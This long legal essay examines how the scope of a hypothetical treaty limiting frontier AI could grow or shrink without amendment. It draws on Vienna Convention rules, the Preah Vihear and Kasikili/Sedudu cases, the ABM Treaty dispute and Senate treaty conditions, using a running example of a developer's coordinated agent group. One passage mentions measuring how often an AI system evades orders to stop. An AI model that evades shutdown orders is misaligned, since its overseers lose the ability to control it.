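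The reply is stronger for a new AI treaty than for a treaty from 1858. Since 2009, government lawyers have known how the International Court of Justice is likely to read a generic term in a permanent treaty, so a state that accepts "AI system" without a qualification has had fair warning. But negotiators often choose a vague term because they can't agree on a precise one. If they chose "AI system" because they were split over whether to include agent groups, a later ruling would give one side what it had failed to win in the talks. The presumption is easiest to defend when a new system clearly belongs to the agreed class and creates the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

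### Wording that fixes a meaning or leaves it open

Because the presumption depends on what the parties intended, they can strengthen or displace it through their wording.

| Part of the treaty | Suggests a fixed meaning | Suggests an evolving meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main definition | "Means" followed by a closed list of systems | A general class, with examples after "includes" |
| Method | "Trained by adjusting a neural network's parameters" | "However developed, combined or deployed" |
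| Outside technical standard | The edition in force at signature | The standard "as revised from time to time" |
| Duration | Five years, renewable only by fresh consent | No end date |
| Exemption | "Methods in common use at signature" | "Research" or "medical use", without a date |

The parties can make different choices for different terms. States that worry most about unforeseen dangers could leave the main definition open and tie the exemptions to a date, which would have roughly the effect of the EU's gene-editing ruling. States that worry more about growing obligations could do the reverse. A party could also ask for a clause that fixes all technical terms to their meaning at signature. That would probably defeat the presumption, but the parties would then need an amendment to cover new kinds of system.

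## Scope changed by the parties' conduct and silence

Careful wording protects a state less if the state then applies the treaty more broadly than the text suggests. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, a state's conduct in applying a treaty can help establish the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. The home state could therefore help bring its developer's agents under the AI treaty if its officials file reports that treat the agents as covered, or if it stays silent while other governments act as if the agents were covered.

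### What counts as practice

Conduct qualifies as practice only if it applies the treaty. The International Law Commission counts official acts that carry out the treaty, laws that implement it, national court judgments, and official statements about its meaning, even those made during a lawsuit. The state must also act in good faith. An honest mistake can still count, but not a manifest misapplication, so a government that left a dangerous system off its declarations to hide it could not later cite the omission as practice.

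The conduct must also be the parties' own. An official's function matters more than rank, because ministers rarely apply treaties themselves. In a dispute over French taxes on the pensions of retired UNESCO staff, arbitrators accepted in principle that the tax office's practice of not collecting the tax could count, but they gave decisive weight to contrary statements from the French government. The Commission considers that junior officials' practice counts if it is clear enough, the government can be expected to know about it, and the government has not contradicted it within a reasonable time.

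A tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States refused to treat the acts of American banks as the practice of the United States. Likewise, an AI developer's voluntary registration of its agent groups does not count as its home state's conduct unless the state had authorised the developer to report on its behalf.

Finally, the conduct must show that the parties agree on what the treaty means. The parties reach a subsequent agreement through one common act, while practice consists of separate acts that add up to a common position. In 2008, for example, NAFTA arbitrators considered several actions by Canada, Mexico and the United States. They found too little evidence of a subsequent agreement, but decided that the same evidence was practice establishing that the three governments agreed on the treaty's meaning.

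Conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions lets an interpreter treat a party's silence as acceptance of the other parties' practice "when the circumstances call for some reaction", so not every party has to act. But under Conclusion 6, parties have not taken a position on a treaty's meaning if they have merely made a practical arrangement or agreed not to apply the treaty for a while.

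Under Conclusion 9, the weight of practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. Ten years of declarations that name "groups of agents running on one model" would therefore carry far more weight than one year of entries under "other systems".

A practice that only some parties follow falls under Article 32, so an interpreter may use it but doesn't have to. A World Trade Organization panel did this in 2000 when it cited several countries' copyright laws to confirm that an international agreement allowed minor exceptions. The panel expressly declined to say whether those laws would have met the stricter test. One state's conduct can be enough for Article 32, but it won't carry much weight, and the Commission quotes an investment tribunal's statement that "[t]he view of one State does not make international law".

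### The map that Thailand did not dispute

The best-known case on silence is *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), which the International Court of Justice decided before the Vienna Convention existed. In 1904, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed that part of their border would follow a watershed and that a joint commission would mark it out. Siam asked French officers to prepare maps, one of which showed the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side.

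The map did not bind anyone when the French produced it, because the joint commission had never approved it. But Siam's interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French for the maps and asked for more copies to send to provincial governors. When he visited the temple in 1930, after leaving that office, a French official received him there under the French flag, and Siam did not protest. The Bangkok Post's *Temple ruling shocks Thailand* lists other occasions when the judges thought Thailand could have raised the matter, including treaty negotiations in 1925 and 1937 and a conciliation commission in 1947. Thailand also kept publishing maps that showed the temple in Cambodia.

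Thailand argued that it had no reason to protest because it had always believed the temple was its own and had administered it. The judges rejected this by nine votes to three. They held that Thailand had accepted the map through its conduct, that the map had become part of the treaty settlement, and that they did not need to work out where the watershed ran.

A government can easily read too much into the judgment. Besides staying silent, Thailand had requested, distributed and used the map. Only two states were involved, and the map was specific about Thailand's own territory. The nearest equivalent under the AI treaty would be a list of covered systems that named the developer's agent group and that the home state received, distributed to its ministries and used for years. The home state's failure to answer another government's press release would be much weaker evidence.

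### Abstentions in the Security Council

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for most of the Security Council's important decisions. On a natural reading, a permanent member that abstains has not concurred, so the decision fails. From its early years, however, the Council let decisions pass despite voluntary abstentions.

This practice came before the International Court of Justice (1971) after the Security Council asked it about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained on it. The judges disagreed, finding that rulings by the Council's presidents and the positions of its members, particularly the permanent ones, had consistently treated an abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted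 this. The practice had also continued after a 1965 amendment that raised the number of votes required under the same paragraph but kept the phrase "concurring votes".

*The Practice of Voluntary Abstentions by Permanent Members of the Security Council* (Stavropoulos, 1967) notes that lawyers have cited these abstentions as a classic example of practice affecting a multilateral treaty. The example is strong because the practice prevailed over what looks like the plain meaning of the treaty's words. But the permanent members, which had the most to lose, helped create the practice and gained from it, because they could let a resolution pass without supporting it and still veto the next one. The home state of an AI developer would get no comparable benefit from a wider treaty, so a tribunal should be slower to assume that the state agreed to one.

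### Farmers on a disputed island

In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), decades of conduct did not prove any agreement. In 1890, Britain and Germany placed a colonial border in the "main channel" of the Chobe River, which divides around an island. Botswana said the main channel was the northern one, which would give it the island, while Namibia said it was the southern one.

Namibia pointed out that the Masubia, a people from its side of the river, had long farmed the island openly. The judges said this could count as practice only if the authorities on Namibia's side had linked the farming to a belief that the border ran through the southern channel, and the authorities on Botswana's side had known this and accepted it as confirming the border. The evidence showed neither. People in the area used the land seasonally, and Botswana's side had apparently tolerated them because the farming seemed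 unrelated to the treaty.

Botswana's evidence also fell short. A 1912 report for the British supported its position, but Britain had apparently never shown the report to Germany. Local officials on both sides corresponded about the island from 1947 to 1951, but they disagreed about the border and settled for a practical arrangement. A joint survey in 1985 favoured the northern channel, but the two governments had not agreed to be bound by it.

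The International Court of Justice still awarded the island to Botswana, by eleven votes to four, mainly because of the ordinary meaning of "main channel". According to the International Law Commission, the judges accepted that the unshared 1912 report could support a conclusion they had reached by other means. Partial practice typically plays this supporting role under Article 32.

### Whether practice can modify a treaty

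Abstention in the Security Council raises the awkward question of whether states that consistently act against the natural meaning of a treaty's words have interpreted the treaty or changed it. Article 38 of the International Law Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention allowed practice to modify a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. The United Nations' *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) records the delegates' debate on the article on 25 April 1968.

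Several of the article's defenders were also scholars of treaty law. Mustafa Kamil Yasseen, who represented Iraq, argued that sovereign states can change their agreements in any form they like, as long as their agreement is clear. Argentina's delegate agreed, citing the jurists Arnold McNair and Charles de Visscher, and asked how states could be breaking a treaty if all of them had agreed to apply it differently. Humphrey Waldock, the British professor who had guided the Commission's work on treaties, based the rule on good faith. He argued that a state that takes a position on a treaty's meaning and lets another state act on it should not be able to call that state's conduct illegal later.

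Opponents doubted that anyone could tell when such an agreement existed. The Soviet delegate said it would be hard to know which part of a treaty had changed, and when. The American delegate worried that vice-consuls and third secretaries might modify a treaty by misreading it, without their governments' knowledge. Uruguay's delegate made probably the best objection in principle, which was that a practice that eventually modifies a treaty must begin as a breach of it, so the rule would reward the states that stopped complying first. Guinea's delegate feared that a majority could use the rule to penalise the minority that had kept to the text.

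The delegates deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all voted for deletion. But the vote does not prove that practice can never modify a treaty. Poland's delegate, who accepted that unanimous practice could do this, wanted to delete the article because he thought the subject lay outside a convention on written treaties. Shabtai Rosenne, the Israeli delegate and a scholar of treaty law, thought other articles already covered the rule.

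Lawyers from Asia and Africa had also disagreed about the draft. The records of AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body for the two continents, describe two views. One was that practice was too vague a basis for modifying treaties, and the other was that the article was acceptable if "parties" meant all the parties. According to AALCO, a subcommittee explained that an amendment changes the text, while a modification may change only how the treaty operates.

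Each camp can cite later court rulings. In the 2009 river case, the International Court of Justice said that practice can lead to a departure from the parties' original intent if it reflects a tacit agreement. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights went further in a case about an article that expressly permitted the death penalty. Nearly all member states had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty, and all were observing a moratorium on executions. The judges thought this strongly indicated that the states had amended the article. Conclusion 7 of the International Law Commission is more cautious, with a presumption that parties mean to interpret a treaty rather than amend it.

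Rosenne told the 1968 conference that the consequences of interpretation and modification were in practice "substantially the same". That is true when the treaty's words are broad. If all 60 parties to the AI treaty treat a group of agents as "an AI system", a tribunal can call this interpretation without mentioning modification. But the distinction matters for the annex, which counts only the computation used in training. If all 60 parties also began to count the computation used to run the agents, a tribunal would have to either say that practice had changed the annex or apply the annex as written.

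### How often the argument succeeds

There seems to be no published count of how often states win with arguments based on later practice. The International Law Commission describes dozens of cases but arranges them by legal point and does not tally the results. A tally would be hard to interpret, because governments mostly go to court when they disagree, and a wider meaning that all parties quietly accept may never reach a court.

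The known cases suggest that conduct settles a treaty's meaning more easily when there are few parties. Two states settled the meaning of a border treaty this way in the temple case, and three states settled the meaning of a trade agreement this way in the NAFTA case. With dozens of parties, judges more often use practice to confirm an answer they have already reached. The European Court of Human Rights did this in a 1995 case, where it called a practice practically universal although two states may have departed from it. In the right-to-strike case, open objections from a few governments were enough to block a finding of agreement. The Security Council example is an exception, but it took place inside a permanent organisation that voted on resolutions all year.

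### The agent group and the reporting form

Suppose the AI treaty's 60 parties each send the secretariat a yearly declaration of their covered systems. In the first year, without a request from any government, the secretariat adds a line to the form for "coordinated groups of agents".

The new line is not practice of the parties, because the secretariat is not a party. The line may not even reflect a view on what the treaty means. A Hong Kong court once considered a booklet presented as reflecting the "common view" of the British and Chinese members of a joint group. The court found that the booklet was not a subsequent agreement, because its purpose was not to interpret the treaty between the two countries. The secretariat could similarly argue that the purpose of its form is to collect information. The home state risks little by ignoring the new line, since an administrative form rarely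 calls for a legal reply, but objecting is also easiest now. A short letter asking the secretariat to mark the line "voluntary" would probably be enough.

Over the next four years, 47 parties, including the home state, fill in the line. These reports are conduct of the parties, and governments send them to comply with the treaty. It is harder to establish why they filled in the line. If officials thought the treaty required it, the reports support the objecting state. If they were only completing every box, the reports are more like the farming on the Chobe island, which was done openly but was not evidence about the border.

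The home state's own reports pose the greatest risk to its position. A junior official in the industry ministry may have written them, but the official's rank will not help the state much if that office is responsible for the declarations. The government could protect itself by adding one sentence to the reports each year: "We provide this information voluntarily and do not accept that the treaty covers groups of agents." Other parties could still agree among themselves that it does, but no one could count the home state among them.

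The other 13 parties leave the line blank, perhaps because they reject the wider reading or because they have no agent groups. A country with no AI developers has little reason to react to the form, so a tribunal shouldn't infer much from its silence.

Turkey's delegate warned in 1968 that if flexible practice can change a treaty, governments may apply it rigidly to protect themselves. In the AI case, the home state's lawyers might advise it to report only what the treaty clearly requires, and other governments would then know less about the agents.

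In the sixth year, the secretariat publishes guidance stating that "the parties treat coordinated groups of agents as covered", and cites the 47 reports. The guidance may be useful evidence of the parties' practice. The International Law Commission, for example, accepts a UN committee's table of national measures against weapons of mass destruction as evidence of state practice under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. But such evidence is not itself state practice, and an Australian court rejected the argument that the UN refugee agency's handbook was in itself an expression of state practice. The guidance also overstates its evidence, because it attributes the practice of 47 parties to the parties as a whole, and the home state may have reported voluntarily.

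Conclusion 13 would give the home state some protection if a panel of independent experts set up by the treaty had written the guidance. Under that conclusion, an interpreter must not presume that a silent party accepts the panel's interpretation. States can't be expected to answer every expert report. The conclusion doesn't apply directly to a secretariat's staff, but it would be odd to give their guidance more effect than an expert panel's.

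The home state should still correct the guidance in writing, and it has much more reason to do so if the secretariat asks each government for comments by a fixed date. If the parties adopted the guidance at their annual meeting, the rules on conference decisions would apply instead. Silence is riskiest when the objecting state writes to the home state directly: "We consider your developer's 400 agents to be one system under the treaty. Please tell us by 1 June if you disagree." A reasonable government would answer that letter, and a home state that doesn't is in much the same position as Siam was with the map.

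A state that joined the treaty in the seventh year would pose another problem. A delegate raised the position of late joiners in the 1968 debate, but the conference did not resolve it. The objecting state could argue that the newcomer could have read the guidance before joining. The newcomer could reply that it had ratified only the treaty, not the secretariat's files.

In the eighth year, the objecting state asks a tribunal to find that the parties have agreed to the wider reading. If the home state disclaimed that reading from the start, the tribunal should refuse. The disclaimer would defeat only the argument that the parties' practice established an agreement. The tribunal could still use the other 46 reports under Article 32, and it might decide that the ordinary meaning of "an AI system" includes the agents.

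If the home state filed its reports without comment and never answered the letter, the tribunal could well find that it had accepted the wider reading. This would not prove that all 60 parties had accepted it, because some of the 13 governments that left the line blank may never have had a reason to respond. The tribunal might then follow the temple case and hold the home state to its own conduct in its dispute with the objecting state, without deciding what the treaty means for the other parties.

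If the home state first objects in the eighth year, its lawyers will have to explain the earlier reports. They could say that the ministry was only filling in a form and that nobody had thought about the law. That argument might succeed if the reports were vague and no other government had written. It would be weaker if the state had left a letter about the same 400 agents unanswered, because it would then resemble Thailand's explanation for its silence about the map.

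## How legislatures and treaty drafters limit unapproved expansion

If a ministry reports agent groups on a form for several years, it may commit its country to a wider reading of the treaty before parliament hears of it. In many countries, parliament must approve a major treaty before the government can ratify it, and members rely on what officials tell them the treaty covers. If the government later accepts a different meaning, the country has obligations that parliament never discussed. The United States had a long dispute over this in the 1980s, although in that case the government wanted a treaty to cover less.

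### Lasers and the missile treaty of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, in 1972. They expected limits on missile defences to slow the race to build missiles. Article II defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based.

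The negotiators also planned for new technology. Agreed Statement D, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If such systems appeared, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them and adopt those limits by amending the treaty.

For thirteen years, American officials told Congress that Article V also covered these systems, so neither country could test an anti-missile laser in space. Then, on 6 October 1985, National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts and restricted only their deployment. This reading would allow such tests under the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Ronald Reagan's research programme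 on missile defence. People called the old reading "narrow", although it banned more, and the new one "broad".

Much of the argument was about the word "currently". On the narrow reading, Article II defines an ABM system by what it does, and missiles, launchers and radars were only the components in use in 1972. A laser in orbit that shoots down missiles is therefore an ABM system, and Article V bans it. Statement D still has a purpose on this reading because it covers fixed lasers on land, which Article V does not ban. A government could test those lasers at agreed ranges but not deploy them until both sides had settled the limits.

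The narrow reading of Article II fits the text better than the broad reading, on which the article covers only technology that existed in 1972. Statement D calls future devices based on new physics "ABM systems", which makes little sense if such devices can't be ABM systems. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the broad reading in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. It also argued that the negotiators must have expected governments to develop advanced systems, because they had discussed them separately.

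Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the next day. His *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* called the legal question ambiguous but warned that a literal reading could backfire, because the Soviet Union could also insist on the wording of single sentences. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. Another agreed statement exempted radars that track objects in space, and the American case depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty.

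In a White House directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, Reagan called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one. Secretary of State George Shultz announced this decision after complaints from Congress and European allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Comply With ABM Pact on ‘Star Wars’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reported that Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that the broader reading would gut the treaty.

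### What the Senate had heard in 1972

The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had found the new, broad reading in classified records of the negotiations. He also claimed that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported it, an error he later blamed on "young lawyers" on his staff. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, checked the hearings and reported in March 1987 that he had "not identified a single statement" that explicitly supported the broad reading. He found a series of authoritative statements that the treaty banned testing lasers and similar weapons in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*.

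The negotiating record was secret, which made it harder to argue about in public. Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican who had spent six hours reading it, said that American negotiators had tried to get the narrow reading, failed, and then told the Senate they had succeeded. Nunn studied the record himself and concluded the opposite. But he admitted that if Wilson was right, there would be "a first-class royal mess", because the superpowers would have agreed to one contract and the Senate would have ratified another.

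The New York Review of Books pointed out that if the President and the Senate had approved different bargains, there might have been no joint act sufficient under the Constitution to bind the United States.

Even if Wilson was right about 1972, the broad reading would probably have failed before an international tribunal. American officials had stated the narrow reading for thirteen years, and the Soviet government was now insisting on it. Without waiting for a ruling, Congress used its 1987 defence authorisation act to block tests that only the broad reading would have allowed.

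The dispute ended on 13 July 1993, when the Clinton administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the narrow reading was correct. The administration's *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses* describes the bans as applying "without regard to the technology utilized".

The American government tried to narrow a treaty without amending it, so the parties to an AI treaty should expect its scope to shrink or grow without amendment too. For example, the home state of the agents' developer might announce that "training" never included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If nobody objected, much of the developer's computation would no longer count toward the threshold.

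### The 1988 Senate condition

The Senate responded when Reagan asked it to approve the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated two classes of American and Soviet missiles. On 26 May 1988, it voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition to its consent. The condition's sponsor, Senator Joseph Biden, and a committee aide, John Ritch, later gave their account of the fight in an article, *The Treaty Power*.

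Under the condition, the United States must interpret the INF Treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. That shared understanding is based first on the treaty's text and then on authoritative statements about it that the President's representatives made to senators. The government may not adopt a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a statute. Where the President and the Senate reached no shared understanding, ordinary American law applies.

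The White House had proposed a weaker rule, under which an explanation would bind later presidents only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it. Biden and Ritch object that senators rarely debate a point on which everyone agrees, so this test would have made the least controversial parts of a treaty the easiest to reinterpret. They had taken sides in the dispute, but their objection is sound. The Senate voted 67 to 30 to reject an amendment containing the White House test.

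If the United States joined the hypothetical AI treaty on the same condition, whether the treaty covered the agents could depend on one exchange at a hearing. If an official had told senators that "an AI system" means one model behind one interface, a later president would have to go back to Congress before accepting the wider reading. If nobody had asked about groups of agents, the condition would do little to prevent a later president from accepting it.

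The condition applies only inside the United States and doesn't change what the treaty means for other parties. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. In a letter of 10 June 1988, Reagan complained that the condition could give a treaty one meaning at home and another under international law. Biden and Ritch replied that Reagan's lawyers had never found a real example of such a conflict. They thought that if one arose and talks failed, the United States could withdraw.

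The condition can still have an international effect because it limits what American diplomats can agree to. At a conference that works by consensus, a delegate who may not accept a new interpretation has to object, which prevents a subsequent agreement. The condition would be much less useful where a three-fourths vote binds every party. It also doesn't expressly require diplomats to object to other governments' practice, so they could defeat its purpose by staying silent.

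The Senate dealt with new technology separately and more effectively. Some senators wanted to know whether the INF Treaty covered missiles carrying futuristic weapons instead of warheads. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged notes confirming that the treaty covered missiles carrying weapons based on current or future technologies. This interpretation bound the Soviet Union too, because it had agreed to it before the treaty entered into force.

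Legislators can also try to reinterpret a treaty. In 1995 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have unilaterally defined which systems the ABM Treaty covered. An *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate*, which Senator John Glenn submitted, concluded that the bill would have put the United States in violation of the treaty. A rule that protects a legislature's understanding of a treaty doesn't necessarily protect the other parties.

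### Two court decisions on later commitments

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more flexible view of parliamentary consent. In April 1999 the German government and its NATO allies adopted a new strategic concept, which gave the alliance a role in crises other than an attack on a member. The text of the 1949 treaty stayed the same, but the PDS, a left-wing party in the German parliament, argued that the government had in effect amended it and needed parliament's approval.

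The court rejected this on 22 November 2001. It found that the allies had developed the existing treaty without intending to amend it, and that the concept stayed within the programme parliament had accepted when it approved German membership. The government would have needed fresh approval for a change beyond that programme, and it could not take part if NATO stopped serving peace. In 2007 the court applied a similar test to the alliance's mission in Afghanistan, and the government won again.

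Under this test, Germany could probably accept that "an AI system" includes groups of agents without a new vote in parliament, because preventing loss of control is what parliament would have approved. If the parties began to use the treaty against unemployment caused by AI, the government would need parliament's approval. A programme described as broadly as "preventing catastrophe" would still leave room for many new duties, so a parliament that wants more control should write a narrower approval.

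An American court was stricter in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The parties later approved an amount for the United States, with conditions about using existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), claiming that the agency's rule broke those conditions.

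The appeals court in Washington ruled against NRDC. It treated the parties' later decisions as political commitments between governments, not as law that an American court could enforce. The judges worried that enforcing them would let an international meeting make domestic law without Congress acting. A conference could therefore decide that the treaty covers the agent group, and an American court might still refuse to make a regulator apply that decision. Congress could solve this with a statute, but until it did, the United States might be breaking the treaty even though the American developer had complied with domestic law.

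### Lists, declarations and objections

Drafters can limit expansion in the treaty itself, before any parliament or court has to react. The most direct way is a closed list, which excludes a new kind of system until the parties add it. The text has to make clear that the list is closed. The broad reading of the ABM Treaty would have been much stronger if the treaty had omitted the word "currently". A developer can still avoid a closed list by building a kind of system that isn't on it.

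When a state joins an agreement that contains a general definition, it can attach an interpretive declaration stating how it understands a term. The home state might declare that it takes "an AI system" to mean a single model. Other parties would then find it difficult to claim that it had agreed to the wider reading, but the declaration doesn't bind them. If the text can't be read that way, they may treat the declaration as a reservation and reject it.

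It is safer to ask the other side whether it agrees. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether the Soviets agreed that the ban on mobile land-based ABM systems ruled out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. In April the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding" on this. The *Agreed Statements* document classifies that exchange separately from unilateral American statements, such as a warning about strengthening the defences around Soviet early-warning radars. Negotiators often don't ask, however, because the other side may say no.

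The treaty could also require the secretariat to notify every government of any proposed new interpretation, and require governments to record any objections in a public register within 90 days. The treaty would have to specify what silence means, because under the general rules that depends on the circumstances. If silence counts as consent, a small foreign ministry that misses the notice may accept a duty by accident. If silence doesn't count as consent, the register is fairer, but a state can keep its position vague by never replying. Governments may also object to everything as a precaution, which would make it hard to tell from the register what they actually oppose.

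An opt-out goes further, because it exempts the objecting state from the new rule altogether. Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a rule change within a set period isn't bound by it. Norway objected to the 1982 decision to pause commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Opt-outs let the other parties adopt new rules without unanimity. But the home state of the agents' developer would be the first to use one, and the duty would then bind mainly the countries that have no such agents.

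### Denying powers to a secretariat

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 states that nothing in it gives the WHO secretariat or its Director-General the authority to order a country to change its laws or policies, or to impose measures such as lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. Fears that the WHO would gain such powers led the United States to reject the 2024 health amendments. A government can cite the clause if an official claims such a power, and the clause gives a court a reason not to read one into the vaguer articles.

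However, the clause names only the staff. It doesn't prevent the parties from adopting new duties together, or governments from following advice that the staff can't enforce. The ILO's experts couldn't bind governments either, but their reading of the strike convention still received "great weight".

An AI treaty with an equally broad denial would prevent its secretariat from turning a series of small decisions into a rule. But it could leave nobody able to classify a dangerous system between annual meetings. Under a narrower clause, the secretariat could classify one system at a time, but its decisions wouldn't apply to other developers until the parties endorsed the reasoning. It could then act on the 400 agents in March without settling the case of the two trading companies in September. The secretariat might still treat its earlier decisions as precedents, so it should have to publish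 them.

### Expiry dates and the right to leave

If a treaty expires after a few years, governments can renew it only by consenting to it as it has come to be interpreted. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement that caps the computation used in training, while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke notes that developers can also plan around an expiry date. If they expect the cap to lapse in June, they can spend the spring preparing their largest training runs and lobbying against renewal.

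He would also let a state leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond before it was finished. This scenario has little to do with disputes over scope, in which a government would need time to argue its case and its parliament time to debate leaving.

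Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements, according to the study that Finke cites. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the ABM Treaty required six, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. A shorter period reassures a government that fears being trapped, but it gives the other members less time to persuade that government to stay or to prepare for its departure.

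The right to leave is the strongest protection against unwanted duties, but also the most dangerous to use. Under the ABM Treaty, each party could withdraw if it judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, and the United States left in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. A large AI power could get much of the benefit of leaving by threatening to do so unless the other parties accepted its narrow reading of "an AI system". Finke rates the extraordinary-events clause low on accuracy and verifiability, and would omit it if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

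### When a fixed scope invites avoidance

The case against freezing a treaty's scope is that doing so would reward people for finding what the treaty doesn't cover. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches. Navies then competed to build cruisers at those limits until a 1930 treaty restricted cruisers as well. Drug makers have similarly altered controlled substances just enough that the new molecules aren't on the list, and the UN has counted more than a thousand new psychoactive substances.

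AI developers could adapt faster than shipyards. If training above a threshold is illegal, the most profitable research would be into getting the same ability from less training, from running more copies, or from a method that isn't "training". Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. A treaty that could not be updated to cover new methods might therefore push money and researchers into them while slowing work on existing ones.

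The risk that developers will switch to methods the treaty doesn't cover doesn't justify letting officials extend the treaty whenever they are worried. A new method may be harmless, and an uncovered method that works badly is no threat. The risk is greatest with closed lists and fixed thresholds, because developers can see exactly what these leave uncovered.

### Limits that leave room to adapt

Requiring a legislature to approve every clarification can also keep a treaty from being updated. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia negotiated how to distinguish long-range missile defences, which the ABM Treaty limited, from shorter-range defences, which it did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt unless they were tested against targets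 faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would decide for itself whether faster interceptors complied.

President Clinton at first planned to adopt the line as an agreed statement in the treaty's joint commission, without a Senate vote. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty* called this illegal. A 1994 law required Senate consent, or its equivalent, for any agreement that substantively modified the treaty. The two governments signed the agreements in 1997, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate and they never took effect. The consent requirement prevented an unapproved change, and the treaty stayed vague on the point until it ended.

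The method behind that line is still worth copying. In a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, the legal adviser to the 1972 delegation, agreed that the issue was which devices counted as components, not whether the narrow or the broad reading was right. Nitze described a plan he had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. It would list the new technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set the level of capability at which a device of each type became a component. An AI treaty could likewise define the systems it covers in general terms and authorise the parties to add a measurable test for each new kind, such as a limit on how often a system may evade orders to stop. A parliament would then know what sort of change it had authorised.

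It would also help if the treaty stated Judge Bedjaoui's distinction between a concept and the law that applies to it. The parties could then extend existing duties to groups of agents by interpretation, but would need an amendment to add a new duty. States would have the strictest protection against the changes that would harm them most if they came as a surprise. The WTO has a similar rule that an interpretation must not undermine the provisions on amendment.

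Drafters could also put the expiry date on the expansion instead of on the whole treaty. A decision to cover the agents would come with written reasons, go to every national parliament, and lapse after 18 months unless three-fourths of the parties confirmed it. The treaty could then cover a new method within weeks, and the home state would have less reason to threaten withdrawal because it might win the vote. The 18 months must include at least one annual meeting, or the home state could just wait for the decision to lapse. Even with a meeting, the home state could campaign for abstentions.

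## Which rule applies while a dispute is open

Even with that 18-month limit, the treaty would need a default rule that determines whether a system counts as covered while its status is in dispute. If the developer plans to replace its model in eight months and the parties take fourteen to decide, the default rule is the only one that will ever affect these agents.

A dispute over pulp mills shows how much the interim rule can matter. In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice over two mills planned for the river between them, and asked the judges to halt construction until they had ruled. The judges refused, and by the time they ruled in 2010, one mill had been running for more than two years. They found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate before authorising the mills, but did not order it to dismantle the one that had been built, which kept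 running.

### Four possible defaults

| Default rule | The agents during the dispute | Who has a reason to delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered until cleared | Restricted | The objecting state and the developer's competitors |
| Uncovered until listed | Unrestricted | The home state and the developer |
| Covered temporarily, with automatic expiry | Restricted until a fixed date | The home state, which can wait for the date to pass |
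| Notification without restriction | Unrestricted, but other governments know about them | The home state and the developer |

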